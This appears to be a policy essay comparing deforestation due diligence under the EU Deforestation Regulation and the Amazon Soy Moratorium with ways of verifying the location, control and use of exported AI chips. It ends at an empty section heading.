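# What deforestation due diligence can teach the verification of AI chip location and use

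## Claims about farmland and claims about AI chips

A coffee importer may tell its customers that its beans come from land not cleared since 2020. A company that exports servers may tell its government that the chips in them are in Malaysia and are used by the customer it named. In both cases, the people who rely on the claim are far from what it describes, and the company making it usually gains if they believe it.

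Both kinds of claim now have legal consequences. The European Union's deforestation regulation, the subject of the World Bank's *Due Diligence in Supply Chains*, requires companies to carry out due diligence before they sell their goods. This means finding out, assessing and reducing the risk that the goods break a rule. United States export rules limit where the most advanced AI chips may go. Since November 2026, they have also limited whom some foreign data centres may serve with those chips.

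Forest monitoring predates controls on AI chips. Soybean traders in Brazil agreed in 2006 not to buy from newly cleared Amazon land, while the US chip controls date from October 2022. People designing checks on chips might therefore borrow methods from those who check farms. How much they can borrow is uncertain, because an owner can hide a chip, move it or use it for something else without any change visible from outside.

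### From declaration to penalty

Checks on farms and checks on chips tend to follow the same sequence. First, a supplier or owner declares where something is, where it came from or how it is used. Someone else then makes an independent observation, such as a satellite image of the farm or a timed signal to the chip. If the observation does not fit the declaration, an inspector visits. If the visit confirms a breach, the buyer drops the farm as a supplier, or the government punishes the exporter.

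For AI chips, Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends detection first, then an investigation, then enforcement if the investigation confirms a violation. An article in the trade publication Portfolio Adviser, *Will EUDR's data burden create a 'grey market' for global commodities?*, similarly advises commodity buyers to treat a satellite alert as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for automatic suspension. In practice, enforcement does not always follow this order, because US officials also act on industry tips, intelligence, licensing records and companies' own admissions, any of which can prompt a visit without a prior observation.

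A declaration by itself shows only what someone was willing to state. "Anyone can claim anything with self-reported data," Niels Wielaard, who runs the satellite-monitoring firm Satelligence, told Mongabay in *Companies banking on tech and collaboration to comply with EUDR* (2024). Wielaard's firm sells an alternative to self-reporting, but Ribeiro, De Souza Mendes and colleagues also judge self-reported data unreliable in *Leveraging remote sensing for transparency and accountability in Amazonian commodity supply chains* (2024). Declarations are still worth collecting because they cover facts that no instrument records, such as a customer's name, and because false ones can give prosecutors grounds for a case. Singapore's government investigated the computing company Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers bound for Malaysia, according to the Associated Press in *Trump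 administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

Satellite images can show that a plot lost its trees between two dates, but not that a sack of beans came from that plot. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that remote sensing (observing the ground from satellites or aircraft) works as a check on a supply chain only when the buyer knows where the goods came from, and that buyers still cannot get this information for many supply chains. Brazil's Rural Environmental Registry partly fills this gap by requiring landowners to record their property boundaries. A company can lay those boundaries over a map of recent clearing to find which of its suppliers' farms overlap with it. This check depends on the landowners' declarations. Similarly, a timed signal to a chip can show that the chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server, but not who is using it.

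Inspectors on site can learn things that instruments miss. On a farm, they can find out whether the owner cleared the trees deliberately, by accident or with a permit, and whether someone else claims the land. At a data centre, they could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, proposes these measures in its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements. But a visit covers one place on one day, and inspectors who find the right number of chips learn little about later days unless the cameras stay behind. Visits also take a lot of labour, so Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports and use cheaper methods for routine checks.

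### Satellite images

How much an image shows depends first on its pixel size, the width of ground that each pixel covers. The European Union's free Sentinel-2 images have ten-metre pixels, so a hectare of land fills about a hundred of them. That is enough detail to show a cleared field but not a single felled tree. Commercial images with half-metre pixels have 400 times as many pixels for the same area. Analysts can use them to identify the electrical and cooling equipment around a large data centre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The paper puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

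Revisit time is the interval between a satellite system's passes over the same place, about five days for the Sentinel-2 satellites. It matters when a rule has a cut-off date, after which clearing a forest makes goods from that land unlawful or unacceptable to buyers. Suppose the last usable image of a farm from 2020 was taken in November and shows forest, and the next usable image, from February 2021, shows bare soil. The farmer may have cleared the land before or after a 31 December cut-off, and the two images don't show which.

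Gaps of that length are common in the wet tropics because of cloud. Most familiar satellite images are optical, meaning that the sensor records reflected sunlight, usually in visible and near-infrared light. Leaves reflect much more near-infrared light than bare soil does, so clearing is easy to spot on a clear day. Under cloud, the sensor records the top of the cloud instead of the ground, so a satellite that passes every five days may produce no usable picture for weeks.

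Radar satellites avoid this problem by sending down microwave pulses, which pass through cloud and don't need daylight, and measuring the echo. The strength of the echo depends on the roughness, structure and moisture of the surface, so a forest and a ploughed field usually give different readings. But radar images are grainy, and rain on the soil can change the echo even when the vegetation hasn't changed. Monitors therefore often use both types of image, as *Deep Learning tools to support deforestation monitoring in the Ivory Coast* (2024) does for cocoa farms in a cloudy belt.

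Neither type of image shows what is inside a building. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that optical satellites cannot observe chips directly, but defends using these satellites to track construction and roughly estimate a site's capacity.

### AI chips and the reasons for restricting them

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Manufacturers mount several, often eight, in a server with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Operators stack the servers in racks in a data centre, a building that supplies electricity and removes heat. "Compute" means either the chips' processing capacity or the amount of calculation done with it. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts often express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

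AI chips use a lot of electricity. Nvidia rates one common version of the H100 at up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling add to that. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has capacity for 200,000 chips and a planned supply of 300 megawatts, or about 1,500 watts per chip for the whole facility. Part of that total is IT power, which is the power drawn by the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. A site of this size needs substations and rows of cooling machinery, which are hard to conceal. A few hundred chips can run in an ordinary commercial building without them.

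The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons why governments that want to influence AI development look to chips. Developers of the most advanced models need them, and the compute used to train such models roughly doubled every six months over the preceding decade. Large collections of chips are also easier to monitor than data or algorithms, because they are physical objects kept in known types of building and have to be moved by truck, ship or plane, while anyone with a network connection can copy an algorithm.

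The United States has used its position as home to the leading chip designers to restrict exports, chiefly to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the aim is to limit Chinese-headquartered companies' access to the compute needed to develop and deploy advanced AI models for military and civilian purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which are not a complete ban. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. In November BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.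 It considers these countries unusually exposed to diversion, the movement of exported chips to a place or user the export rules do not allow.

AI chips can be diverted at many points between designer and user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will run it. Most of these chips are made outside the United States, so many never pass through an American port where officials could inspect them.

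Better checks could also allow narrower restrictions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that controls on whole countries block harmless uses of chips along with military ones. They argue that if the US government could verify how a foreign buyer used its chips, American companies might be able to sell more chips abroad without undermining the security aim of the controls.

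### Location, control and use

The claim "these chips are in Malaysia and serve the customer we named" combines claims about location, control and use, and confirming one does not confirm the others. Location is where the chip physically sits. Control is who owns the chip or decides who may run jobs on it, including any parent company of the customer named in the contract. Use is the workload the chip is running, such as training a model or answering users' requests. Avellar divides verification along nearly the same lines, into end-location, end-user and end-use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise treats finding AI compute and confirming that nobody is using it for a large training run as separate goals.

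Location, use and ownership are harder to separate for farmland than for AI chips. A plot cannot move, so its coordinates stay correct, and a soy field is recognisable from above. Ownership can be unclear, but a buyer who only wants to know whether a field was forest in 2020 can often find out without knowing who owns it. A chip in a Malaysian data centre, however, can stay in the same rack while its operator rents it to a new customer on another continent, who starts a new job the same afternoon.

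*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues against location tracking because a chip's location does not show who controls it or how it is used. A chip in a Singapore server, for example, might run regional services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is true, but location still matters for enforcing export licences. If a chip licensed for Malaysia turns up in a country the licence excludes, the exporter has a violation to explain, whatever the chip was computing.

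The evidence also differs for each claim. An inspection or a timed signal provides evidence of location. To check control, an exporter can search company filings for hidden owners before a sale, though Avellar notes that such a search cannot serve as continuing surveillance afterwards. Avellar's near-term method for checking use is to compare the customer's stated purpose with public records of its business. This might expose a furniture wholesaler ordering thousands of AI chips, but it would help much less with a genuine cloud company whose tenants are doing something forbidden.

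All three claims appear in the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its licence requirement for the five named countries depends on location. Its restriction on foreign data centres depends on where their customers, or those customers' parent companies, have their headquarters. Its exemption for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts, depends on use.

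Baker and colleagues also distinguish between declared and undeclared compute, a distinction that applies to all of these claims. Confirming that a known data centre did what its owner reported is a different task from confirming that no unreported data centre exists. Undeclared farms are easier to find than undeclared data centres because satellites photograph farms whether or not they have been declared.

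### False alarms and misses

A check can raise a false alarm about a compliant site or miss a violation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe errors that cause false alarms on coffee farms. A European forest map marked a Brazilian plantation as forest even though it was already growing coffee at the end of 2020, and alert systems can mistake the pruning of coffee bushes for the loss of tree cover. With chips, a slow network connection could prevent an honest owner from showing that a chip is as close to the trusted server as it should be.

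Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. If 100 of 10,000 farms have broken the rule, a check that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant farms will flag 90 violators and 495 of the 9,900 compliant farms. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged farms have broken the rule, and ten violators go undetected. A stricter threshold for flagging farms would reduce the false alarms but let more violators through. This is a good reason to visit a flagged farm before penalizing it, particularly when the penalty is losing access to the market.

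Misses are harder to count, and much harder for chips than for forests. Researchers can estimate how much clearing a map has missed by checking random points across a region in sharper images. They can't sample chips in the same way because no comparable list of chips exists. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but Feldgoise warns that such figures are very uncertain because researchers can base them only on detected smuggling. The true total would be twice the detected amount if 50% of smuggling went undetected, but ten times that amount if 90% did.

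### Comparisons already in print

No published study appears to compare deforestation checks with checks on AI chips, so the comparison here draws on separate evidence about each. Writers on AI have more often looked to nuclear inspection. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes. Krawec rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible. Itemised hardware inventories for data centres, modelled on the agency's lists of nuclear material, get a low rating because no international body has the power to demand them.

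Deforestation rules have less need for such a body because they make the companies that buy and import the goods do much of the work. Chip export controls are moving in a similar direction. BIS is short of staff and money, and Avellar concludes that the most workable checks today are those that private companies help carry out.

The nearest environmental comparison, the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), proposes permits for compute but cautions that "compute is not harm." The same caution applies when comparing chips with forests. A satellite image of forest cleared after the cut-off date shows the damage the rule exists to prevent. A chip's presence in the wrong country breaches a condition of sale, but whether the chip has done any damage depends on what somebody ran on it.

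## The EU Deforestation Regulation: tying a product to a plot of land

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1115 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), often called the EUDR, bars companies from selling certain farm and forest goods in the EU, or exporting them from it, unless they can identify the land the goods came from. It covers seven commodities (cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soya and wood) and a list of products made from them, including chocolate, tyres and wooden furniture.

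According to *How the EU Deforestation Policy Could Reduce Forest Loss Around the World* (Zantow, 2026), demand for farm commodities drives much of the clearing of tropical forest, and the EU is a major source of that demand. European officials have no authority over a farm in Brazil, but they can keep its coffee out of European shops. The regulation therefore places the main duty on the "operator", the company that first places the goods on the EU market, which for a tropical crop is usually the importer.

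The importer must establish that the land has not lost forest to farming since 31 December 2020 and that the producer followed the relevant laws of the producing country. It must file a due diligence statement before selling the goods.

### What counts as forest, and which laws apply

The European Union defines a forest as an area of more than half a hectare with trees taller than five metres and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground, or with trees able to reach those thresholds. Land used mainly for farming does not count as forest, even if it meets these thresholds. Deforestation means converting forest to agricultural use, whatever the cause. If a wildfire destroys a forest in 2022 and a farmer then plants coffee there, the coffee does not qualify as deforestation-free.

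These definitions depend on how people use the land, which satellites record less well than tree cover. Many growers raise coffee under shade trees. Felling the shade trees on an old plantation may look like a violation in satellite images, but it is not deforestation, because the land was already a farm. On a plain reading of the text, a grower who planted coffee beneath standing forest in 2022 has deforested it, because "agricultural use" includes crops grown under tree cover. Satellite images may not reveal this, since the planting may leave the canopy almost unchanged.

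The relevant local laws are those concerning the legal status of the area of production, including rules on land rights, environmental protection, labour, human rights, tax and corruption, and the principle that Indigenous peoples must give free, prior and informed consent. Satellite images are little help in checking compliance with most of these laws. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, the European Commission's guidance of May 2026 lets importers begin with public information, such as the World Bank's governance indicators, before deciding whether to collect documents in depth. In practice, an importer may check each plot for deforestation but rely mostly on country-level information to check for illegality.

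### A coffee consignment from farm to port

Suppose an importer in Hamburg buys 320 sacks of unroasted coffee, weighing 19,200 kilograms in all, from a cooperative in Minas Gerais, Brazil. The beans come from twelve farms. Nine have coffee plots of about two hectares, and the other three have plots of more than four hectares.

The importer first collects the latitude and longitude of each plot, to at least six decimal places, and the date or period of the harvest. One point is enough for a plot of up to four hectares. A larger plot needs a polygon, a series of points that traces the boundary. The importer must also record the quantity of coffee and the names of its suppliers and customers, and hold evidence that the coffee meets both the forest condition and the legal one. It keeps all this for five years.

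The sixth decimal place of a degree corresponds to about 11 centimetres at the equator. A phone's satellite positioning is often out by several metres, so the rule sets how precisely people record a location without ensuring that they measure it that accurately. A single point also leaves the boundary of a small plot unknown. To check a two-hectare plot from one point, someone might draw a circle of the same area, with a radius of about 80 metres. If the real plot is a narrow strip beside a forest, the circle will include some of the forest and leave out some of the coffee.

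The importer then assesses the risk that the coffee breaks the rules. It considers the country's risk class, how common deforestation is there, the level of corruption, how often people forge documents, and any claims by Indigenous peoples to the land. It also considers whether someone could have mixed in beans of unknown origin on the way. It may sell the coffee only if it finds "no or only a negligible risk" that the coffee breaks the rules, and it cannot sell if it is unable to get the information it needs.

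#### What a satellite check adds

The EU regulation requires importers to collect "adequately conclusive and verifiable information" but does not oblige them to use satellite images. Images are still an obvious way to get that information when farms are thousands of kilometres away. The importer, or a firm it hires, lays the twelve plots over a map of forest at the end of 2020 and looks for later loss of tree cover. Such maps contain errors, so an overlap between a plot and mapped forest is a reason to look further.

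Suppose eleven plots pass. An image of the twelfth from August 2020 shows a closed canopy, and one from June 2022 shows rows of young bushes. The farmer may have cleared a forest or replanted an old shaded plantation, or the cooperative may have written down the wrong coordinates.

The importer now has to reduce the risk to a negligible level, and the regulation leaves it some choice of method. The importer can ask for more documents, such as dated photographs or land records, or pay for an independent survey or audit. A field visit makes sense if the documents don't explain what the images show, if the polygon overlaps a neighbour's land, if a community claims the plot, or if the declared harvest is larger than the plot could yield.

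The importer can also leave the farm out, which for one farm in twelve will often cost less than sending an auditor to Minas Gerais. A farmer who did nothing wrong could then lose a buyer because of a false alarm that nobody investigated. The regulation mentions training and investment for smallholders as ways to reduce risk, but importers are free to choose other measures.

If an auditor confirms that the farmer cleared forest in 2021, the regulation bars all coffee from that plot, including beans from any bushes that were already there. If the cooperative has already mixed the harvests, the importer cannot pick out the unlawful beans, so none of the container can be sold in the EU.

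However, the penalty applies only to products from the plot that was cleared. A plot is an area within a single property with fairly uniform conditions, so clearing a separate field does not disqualify coffee from the declared one. A farmer could launder beans from a newly cleared field by declaring an old one, and the declared coordinates would pass every satellite check. Catching this would require comparing volumes with likely yields, testing the beans in a laboratory or visiting the farm.

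#### What the importer declares

Once satisfied, the importer files the due diligence statement in an online information system run by the Commission. The statement gives:

- the importer's name, address and customs registration number;
- the product's customs code (0901 for coffee), description and weight;
- the country of production and the coordinates of all the plots;
- a signed confirmation that the importer carried out due diligence and found no more than a negligible risk.

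The importer keeps the supplier's name, the satellite images and the land records in its own files, not in the statement, until an authority asks for them. By filing the statement, the importer takes legal responsibility for the goods, even though it relied on the cooperative for most of the facts.

The system then issues a reference number, which the importer gives to customs when the container reaches Hamburg. Release by customs does not prove that the coffee complies, and national authorities can still check it afterwards.

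### Risk classes and official checks

The Commission sorts countries into three risk classes. It adopted the first list on 22 May 2025, and the law firm Linklaters counted four high-risk countries, 140 low-risk ones and about 50 in between. A country's class determines how much work the importer must do and how many companies the authorities must check.

| Risk class | Countries | Importer's duty | Minimum checks each year |
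|---|---|---|---|
| High | Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Full due diligence | 9% of companies and 9% of the quantity of goods |
| Standard | About 50, including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia | Full due diligence | 3% of companies |
| Low | 140, including all EU members, the United States, China and Australia | Collect the information, but assess only the complexity of the supply chain and the risk of mixing or evasion | 1% of companies |

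The four high-risk countries are classed as such because they are under sanctions, according to Agence Europe's *Regulation on ‘imported deforestation’*. Critics say the Commission rated the other countries on little besides deforestation rates. Canby (2026) objects in *Papua New Guinea and the Failure of EUDR Benchmarking* that this approach neglects illegality, corruption and the risk of evasion, and that it gave Papua New Guinea a low-risk rating.

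The legal text supports part of this objection. The European Union classifies countries by the risk that their goods come from deforested land, not by the risk of illegal production. Yet an importer that buys only from low-risk countries may skip the full assessment of both risks. A country with little deforestation but widespread illegal logging could therefore be classed as low-risk. The importer must return to full due diligence if it learns of a possible breach, but it has less reason to look for one.

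The check rates are minimums, and each EU country must meet them separately for every commodity. If 200 companies in Germany sold coffee from standard-risk countries last year, German authorities would have to check at least six of them this year. The authorities choose which companies to check based on risk and normally arrive without warning.

A check can be done entirely on paper, because it counts towards the minimum once officials have examined the company's due diligence procedures and its records for a specific product. If officials have questions about the records, they can also inspect the goods, order chemical or DNA tests, consult satellite images and carry out field audits. In a country outside the EU, they can audit a farm only if that country agrees.

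Anyone can also prompt a check by sending an authority a "substantiated concern", a reasoned claim based on verifiable information. The authority normally has 30 days to report back on what it did. An environmental group with satellite images of forest cleared for a plantation could submit a concern if it knew which importer bought the crop.

### Seizure and penalties

Authorities may seize goods or suspend their sale as soon as they detect a potential breach. When a shipment is high-risk, they can hold it for three working days, or 72 hours if it is perishable, and extend the hold if they need more time. If they confirm a breach, they can make the company recall the goods, give them to charity or dispose of them.

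Each EU country sets its own penalties within common limits. The maximum fine for a company must be at least 4% of its annual turnover in the EU. For a company with an EU turnover of €500 million, the maximum would be at least €20 million, though a court could impose much less. Authorities can also confiscate the goods and the revenue from them, and exclude the company from public contracts for up to a year. For serious or repeated breaches, they can temporarily ban it from selling the products.

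Fines must also take away the profit from the breach, but that may not deter a company that expects to escape notice. If authorities chose 3% of companies at random and caught every violator they checked, a fine would have to be about 33 times the profit to make cheating unprofitable on average. Choosing companies by risk should catch more violators, if the authorities judge the risk well.

### Who files after the 2025 amendment

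Companies were originally due to comply from December 2024. The EU postponed the start by a year, then by another year in December 2025. Regulation 2025/2650, *amending Regulation (EU) 2023/1115 as regards certain obligations of operators and traders* (2025), made the second postponement and also changed companies' duties.

One reason was the information system. The Commission had built it on TRACES, an EU platform already used for official controls, partly to have it ready in time, according to a document published by the Austrian Parliament. After the system's launch in December 2024, new projections showed far more traffic than planned. Industry and several trading partners, including Brazil, Indonesia and the United States, were also complaining about the cost, The Dairy Site's *EU delays deforestation law rollout to 2027* (2025) reported.

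Under the original law, a large German roaster that bought the Hamburg importer's coffee would have had to make sure the importer had done its due diligence and file a statement of its own. A large supermarket chain selling the roasted coffee would have had similar duties. Now only the company that first places the goods on the market files a statement, as the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments* explains. The roaster must keep the importer's reference number, and the supermarket must record its suppliers and any business customers. Because both are large, they must also register in the system, and they must verify the due diligence if they receive a substantiated concern.

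The amendment also created a lighter procedure for small producers in low-risk countries who sell their own goods directly on the EU market. They file one simplified declaration, with an estimate of the quantity they will sell each year, instead of a statement for each sale. They may give the postal address of the plots or farm instead of coordinates. A family in Austria that sells timber from its own woods could use this procedure. Brazil is a standard-risk country, so the twelve coffee farmers do not qualify, and the importer still needs the coordinates of their plots.

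#### Lower costs and weaker traceability

On 4 May 2026 the Commission published a simplification package with new guidance, proposed changes to the product list and an update to the information system. According to the announcement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation*, the Commission estimated that all the simplifications since 2023 would together cut companies' annual compliance costs by about 75% compared with the original law. Companies never had to comply with the original law, so the estimate compares two forecasts. It also covers only companies' costs, not how many violations the lighter rules will let through.

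The case for simplifying is strongest for the repeated statements. Once the importer has filed the coordinates of the coffee plots, further statements from the roaster and the supermarket would add traffic to the system but no new locations. Small producers in countries with little deforestation also pose less risk than most, and the cost of paperwork is harder for them to bear.

Environmental groups think the amendments reduce traceability. The World Resources Institute says they weakened the regulation by making it easier for certain businesses to show that their goods are deforestation-free. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, warned of new loopholes when the Commission proposed its simplifications in October 2025, before the text was final.

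The objection has most force for postal addresses. An address may lead an inspector to a farmhouse, but it does not show the boundaries of the fields, which are needed to compare the land with a forest map. The amendment's preamble says that the address must clearly correspond to the location of the land, which helps much more with a compact farm than with scattered plots. An annual estimate of quantity also makes it harder to notice when a producer sells more than the land could grow. The European Union recognised the danger, since it ordered a review by June 2030 that must consider whether people are using the small-producer rules to evade the law.

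Removing the repeated statements also has a drawback, because large buyers no longer routinely check the importer's work. Hogan Lovells describes their remaining duty to collect reference numbers as passive. A roaster that receives no number may presume, in good faith, that its supplier was not the company responsible for filing. An importer that never filed could therefore sell to honest buyers who see nothing wrong.

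In July the Commission adopted the changes to the product list, subject to scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, as EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026) reported. They remove leather and add soluble coffee, but only from 30 December 2027. Until then, a factory outside the EU can make instant coffee from beans grown on newly cleared land and sell it in the EU without breaking the regulation. This is a form of leakage, in which the harm moves to a product the rule doesn't cover.

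### How ready companies and authorities are

The law applies from 30 December 2026 to large and medium-sized companies and to small companies in the timber trade. Most other small companies have until 30 June 2027. There is no enforcement record yet, so nobody can say how many violations the checks will catch. EU countries must report on each calendar year by the following 30 April, so the first full-year figures are due in spring 2028.

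A third delay now looks unlikely. In *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, Condon (2026) wrote in September that a briefing for Australian exporters seemed to have removed any doubt about the regulation's start. On 30 October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave the date as 30 December and described big palm oil companies as at risk of violations.

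Companies are unevenly prepared. Mongabay's *Who's implementing EUDR?* (2026), a series of reports on soy, cocoa, palm oil and other trades, found persistent problems with data accuracy, supply chain complexity and the treatment of smallholders. It described Colombia's coffee industry as well placed but wary. *EU Commission finally delivers EUDR implementation, amid ongoing industry concerns* (Barston, 2026) reported continuing unease in the confectionery trade in July.

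The authorities will start without some of their tools. The information system reopened in June 2026, and companies can enter data ahead of the deadline, but its electronic link to national customs systems need not be ready until 1 December 2029. Once the link works, customs officers will see immediately when an authority has marked a shipment for checking, and will have to hold it. Until then, the authorities and customs officers have to share this information by other means.

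### Features to test on AI chips

Some parts of this design, including the duty on the seller, could work without trees or satellites. The importer in Hamburg answers for land it does not own, and may not sell if it cannot find out enough about that land. Under a similar rule for chips, the exporter would have to show where its servers are going and who will use them, and missing evidence would be a reason to refuse the sale. Like the importer, the exporter has money and staff within the regulator's reach even when the goods are abroad. But the importer finishes most of its checks before the sale, while a chip exporter would have to answer for what its customer does for years afterwards.

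A declaration is also easier to disprove when it names a precise place. Satellite images can be used to check a plot with mapped boundaries, but a claim as broad as "grown in Brazil" is almost impossible to check this way. "Installed in Malaysia" is similarly vague, so a chip rule could instead require the serial number of each chip and the address of the building that houses it. Because chips can move, the exporter would have to keep confirming the address.

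The fixed date is harder to copy for chips. The state of a plot on 31 December 2020 cannot change, and anyone can check a claim about it against old images. A condition on a chip's location applies every day after delivery, and an investigator cannot reconstruct where a chip was on a past date unless someone recorded it at the time. Governments could use an inventory of chips on a chosen date as a baseline, but it would cover only the chips they knew about.

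Checks scaled to risk would suit the short-staffed US Bureau of Industry and Security. The dispute over Papua New Guinea shows why officials should base risk classes on the violation they want to find. For chips, this would require evidence of smuggling and hidden ownership, which is much harder to collect than deforestation rates. Labelling a country low-risk also gives smugglers a reason to send goods through it. The EU anticipated this problem with crops and requires its authorities to act at once if they learn that a company may be evading the rules by processing goods from a riskier country in a low-risk one.

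## The Amazon Soy Moratorium: satellite monitoring with buyers who refuse

The EU regulation has no enforcement record yet, but the Amazon Soy Moratorium, an older private agreement, has a record of almost twenty years. From 2006 until early 2026, the companies that bought most of the Brazilian Amazon's soybeans refused to buy beans grown on newly cleared land.

The moratorium began with a threat to soy traders' sales. In May 2006, Greenpeace published a report that linked chicken eaten in Europe to soy from cleared Amazon land and named three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM. Consumer brands targeted by the campaign demanded that the traders act. By July, two trade associations whose members handled about 90% of the Amazon's soy had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. They renewed the ban repeatedly and made it indefinite in 2016.

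### How the traders blocked a farm

The traders agreed not to buy or finance soy grown on Amazon land cleared after 24 July 2006. After Brazil revised its Forest Code in 2012, they excused two years of clearing by moving the cut-off date to 22 July 2008, to match the new law.

A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the checks, which Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) describe in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*. Each year the group commissioned a map of soy fields and compared it with a map of forest cleared since the cut-off date. Where the two overlapped, it used Brazil's Rural Environmental Registry to find the owner and visited some of the farms. It then put violators on a list that every trader had to consult before buying.

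The map of clearings came from PRODES, a public system run by Brazil's space research institute. PRODES measures clearing once a year from the clearest dry-season images, which have pixels of 20 to 30 metres. Its measuring year ends in July, so the traders' cut-off date fell almost exactly at the end of one year's map. Once PRODES has marked an area as cleared, it never marks it again, so it cannot detect later clearing of forest that has grown back.

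The group generally screened only municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy and ignored clearings of 25 hectares or less, according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2021), Rausch's case study for the conservation organization WWF. The first limit mattered little because the 95 municipalities screened in the 2018/19 season held 98% of the soy area in the Amazon biome, according to the mapping firm Agrosatélite.

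Suppose a farmer cleared 40 hectares in 2012 and grazed cattle there. The farmer could keep selling soy from older fields, because the rule did not cover pasture. If the farmer planted soy on the 40 hectares in 2020, the working group would list the farm and the traders would refuse its whole crop, including soy from the older fields. This is stricter than the EU regulation, which bars only the products of the cleared plot.

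In the 2022/23 season the group blocked 2,000 properties, about 5% of the total, with 250,000 hectares of non-compliant soy. *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026) reports that blocked farmers often sold through cooperatives or to smaller traders, usually at a lower price. So the block made clearing less profitable but did not completely stop farmers from selling the soy.

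Satellites could catch a farmer who broke the rule, but to catch a trader who ignored the list, an auditor has to compare the trader's purchases with the list. The Green Grains Protocol, a scheme led by Brazil's federal prosecutors, relies on similar audits, in which each company hires an auditor to check a sample of its purchases. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, expect the protocol to be less consistent than the moratorium because each company also does its own monitoring.

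### Soy moved onto land that was already clear

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) found that nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the agreement. By 2014 the share had dropped to about 1%, although the soy area had grown by 1.3 million hectares. In the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the moratorium did not apply, 11% to 23% of each year's expansion from 2007 to 2013 replaced native vegetation.

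In Mato Grosso, the main soy state, they also found at least 627 soy properties that had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, while the traders had excluded only 115. They concluded that farmers were more likely to obey the traders than the law. But the traders' rule was easier to obey, since it covered only land planted with soy, while the law covered the whole property.

These comparisons cannot show how much forest the traders saved, because Brazil's government was also cracking down on clearing in the Amazon in those years and the Cerrado already had weaker legal protection.

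### Separating the traders from the government

Heilmayr and colleagues tried to isolate the traders' effect. They laid a grid of points two kilometres apart over the Amazon and the Cerrado and recorded whether and when each point lost its forest between 2002 and 2016. They then made three comparisons at once: before and after 2006, Amazon and Cerrado, and land suitable and unsuitable for soy.

The moratorium applied only in the Amazon biome, whose ecological boundary cuts through states and municipalities. Many government policies applied throughout the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that also includes part of the Cerrado. Within that region, forest on both sides of the biome boundary was under those policies, but only one side was under the moratorium. Officials may have concentrated their efforts on the Amazon biome, which should have reduced clearing there on all kinds of land.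 The comparison with land unsuitable for soy accounted for this possibility.

On land suitable for soy, the annual clearing rate fell by 0.70 percentage points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. On unsuitable land the difference was 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. Combining all three comparisons, Heilmayr and colleagues estimated that the moratorium cut the annual rate by 0.66 points, give or take 0.32. This is equivalent to 35% less clearing than would otherwise have happened on that land, or about 18,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years, give or take 9,000.

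That was only a quarter of the total fall in clearing on soy-suitable Amazon land. The estimate of the traders' effect could also include the effect of any government policy that especially reduced clearing on soy land in the Amazon. The result held when the researchers accounted for several such policies, including limits on farm credit and a federal blacklist of municipalities.

They also compared land under different combinations of the moratorium, the working group's screening and the property registry.

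| What applied to the land | Change in annual clearing rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Registry only | −0.05 (could be chance) |
| Moratorium only | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| Moratorium and screening | −1.14 |
| Moratorium and registry | −1.15 |
| Moratorium, screening and registry | −1.53 |

The traders' threat to refuse to buy had no measurable effect where farms were unregistered and nobody was screening the fields, and registration had no measurable effect without the threat. This may be partly because farmers who planned to sell to the big traders had more reason to register.

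### Alerts that send officers to the site

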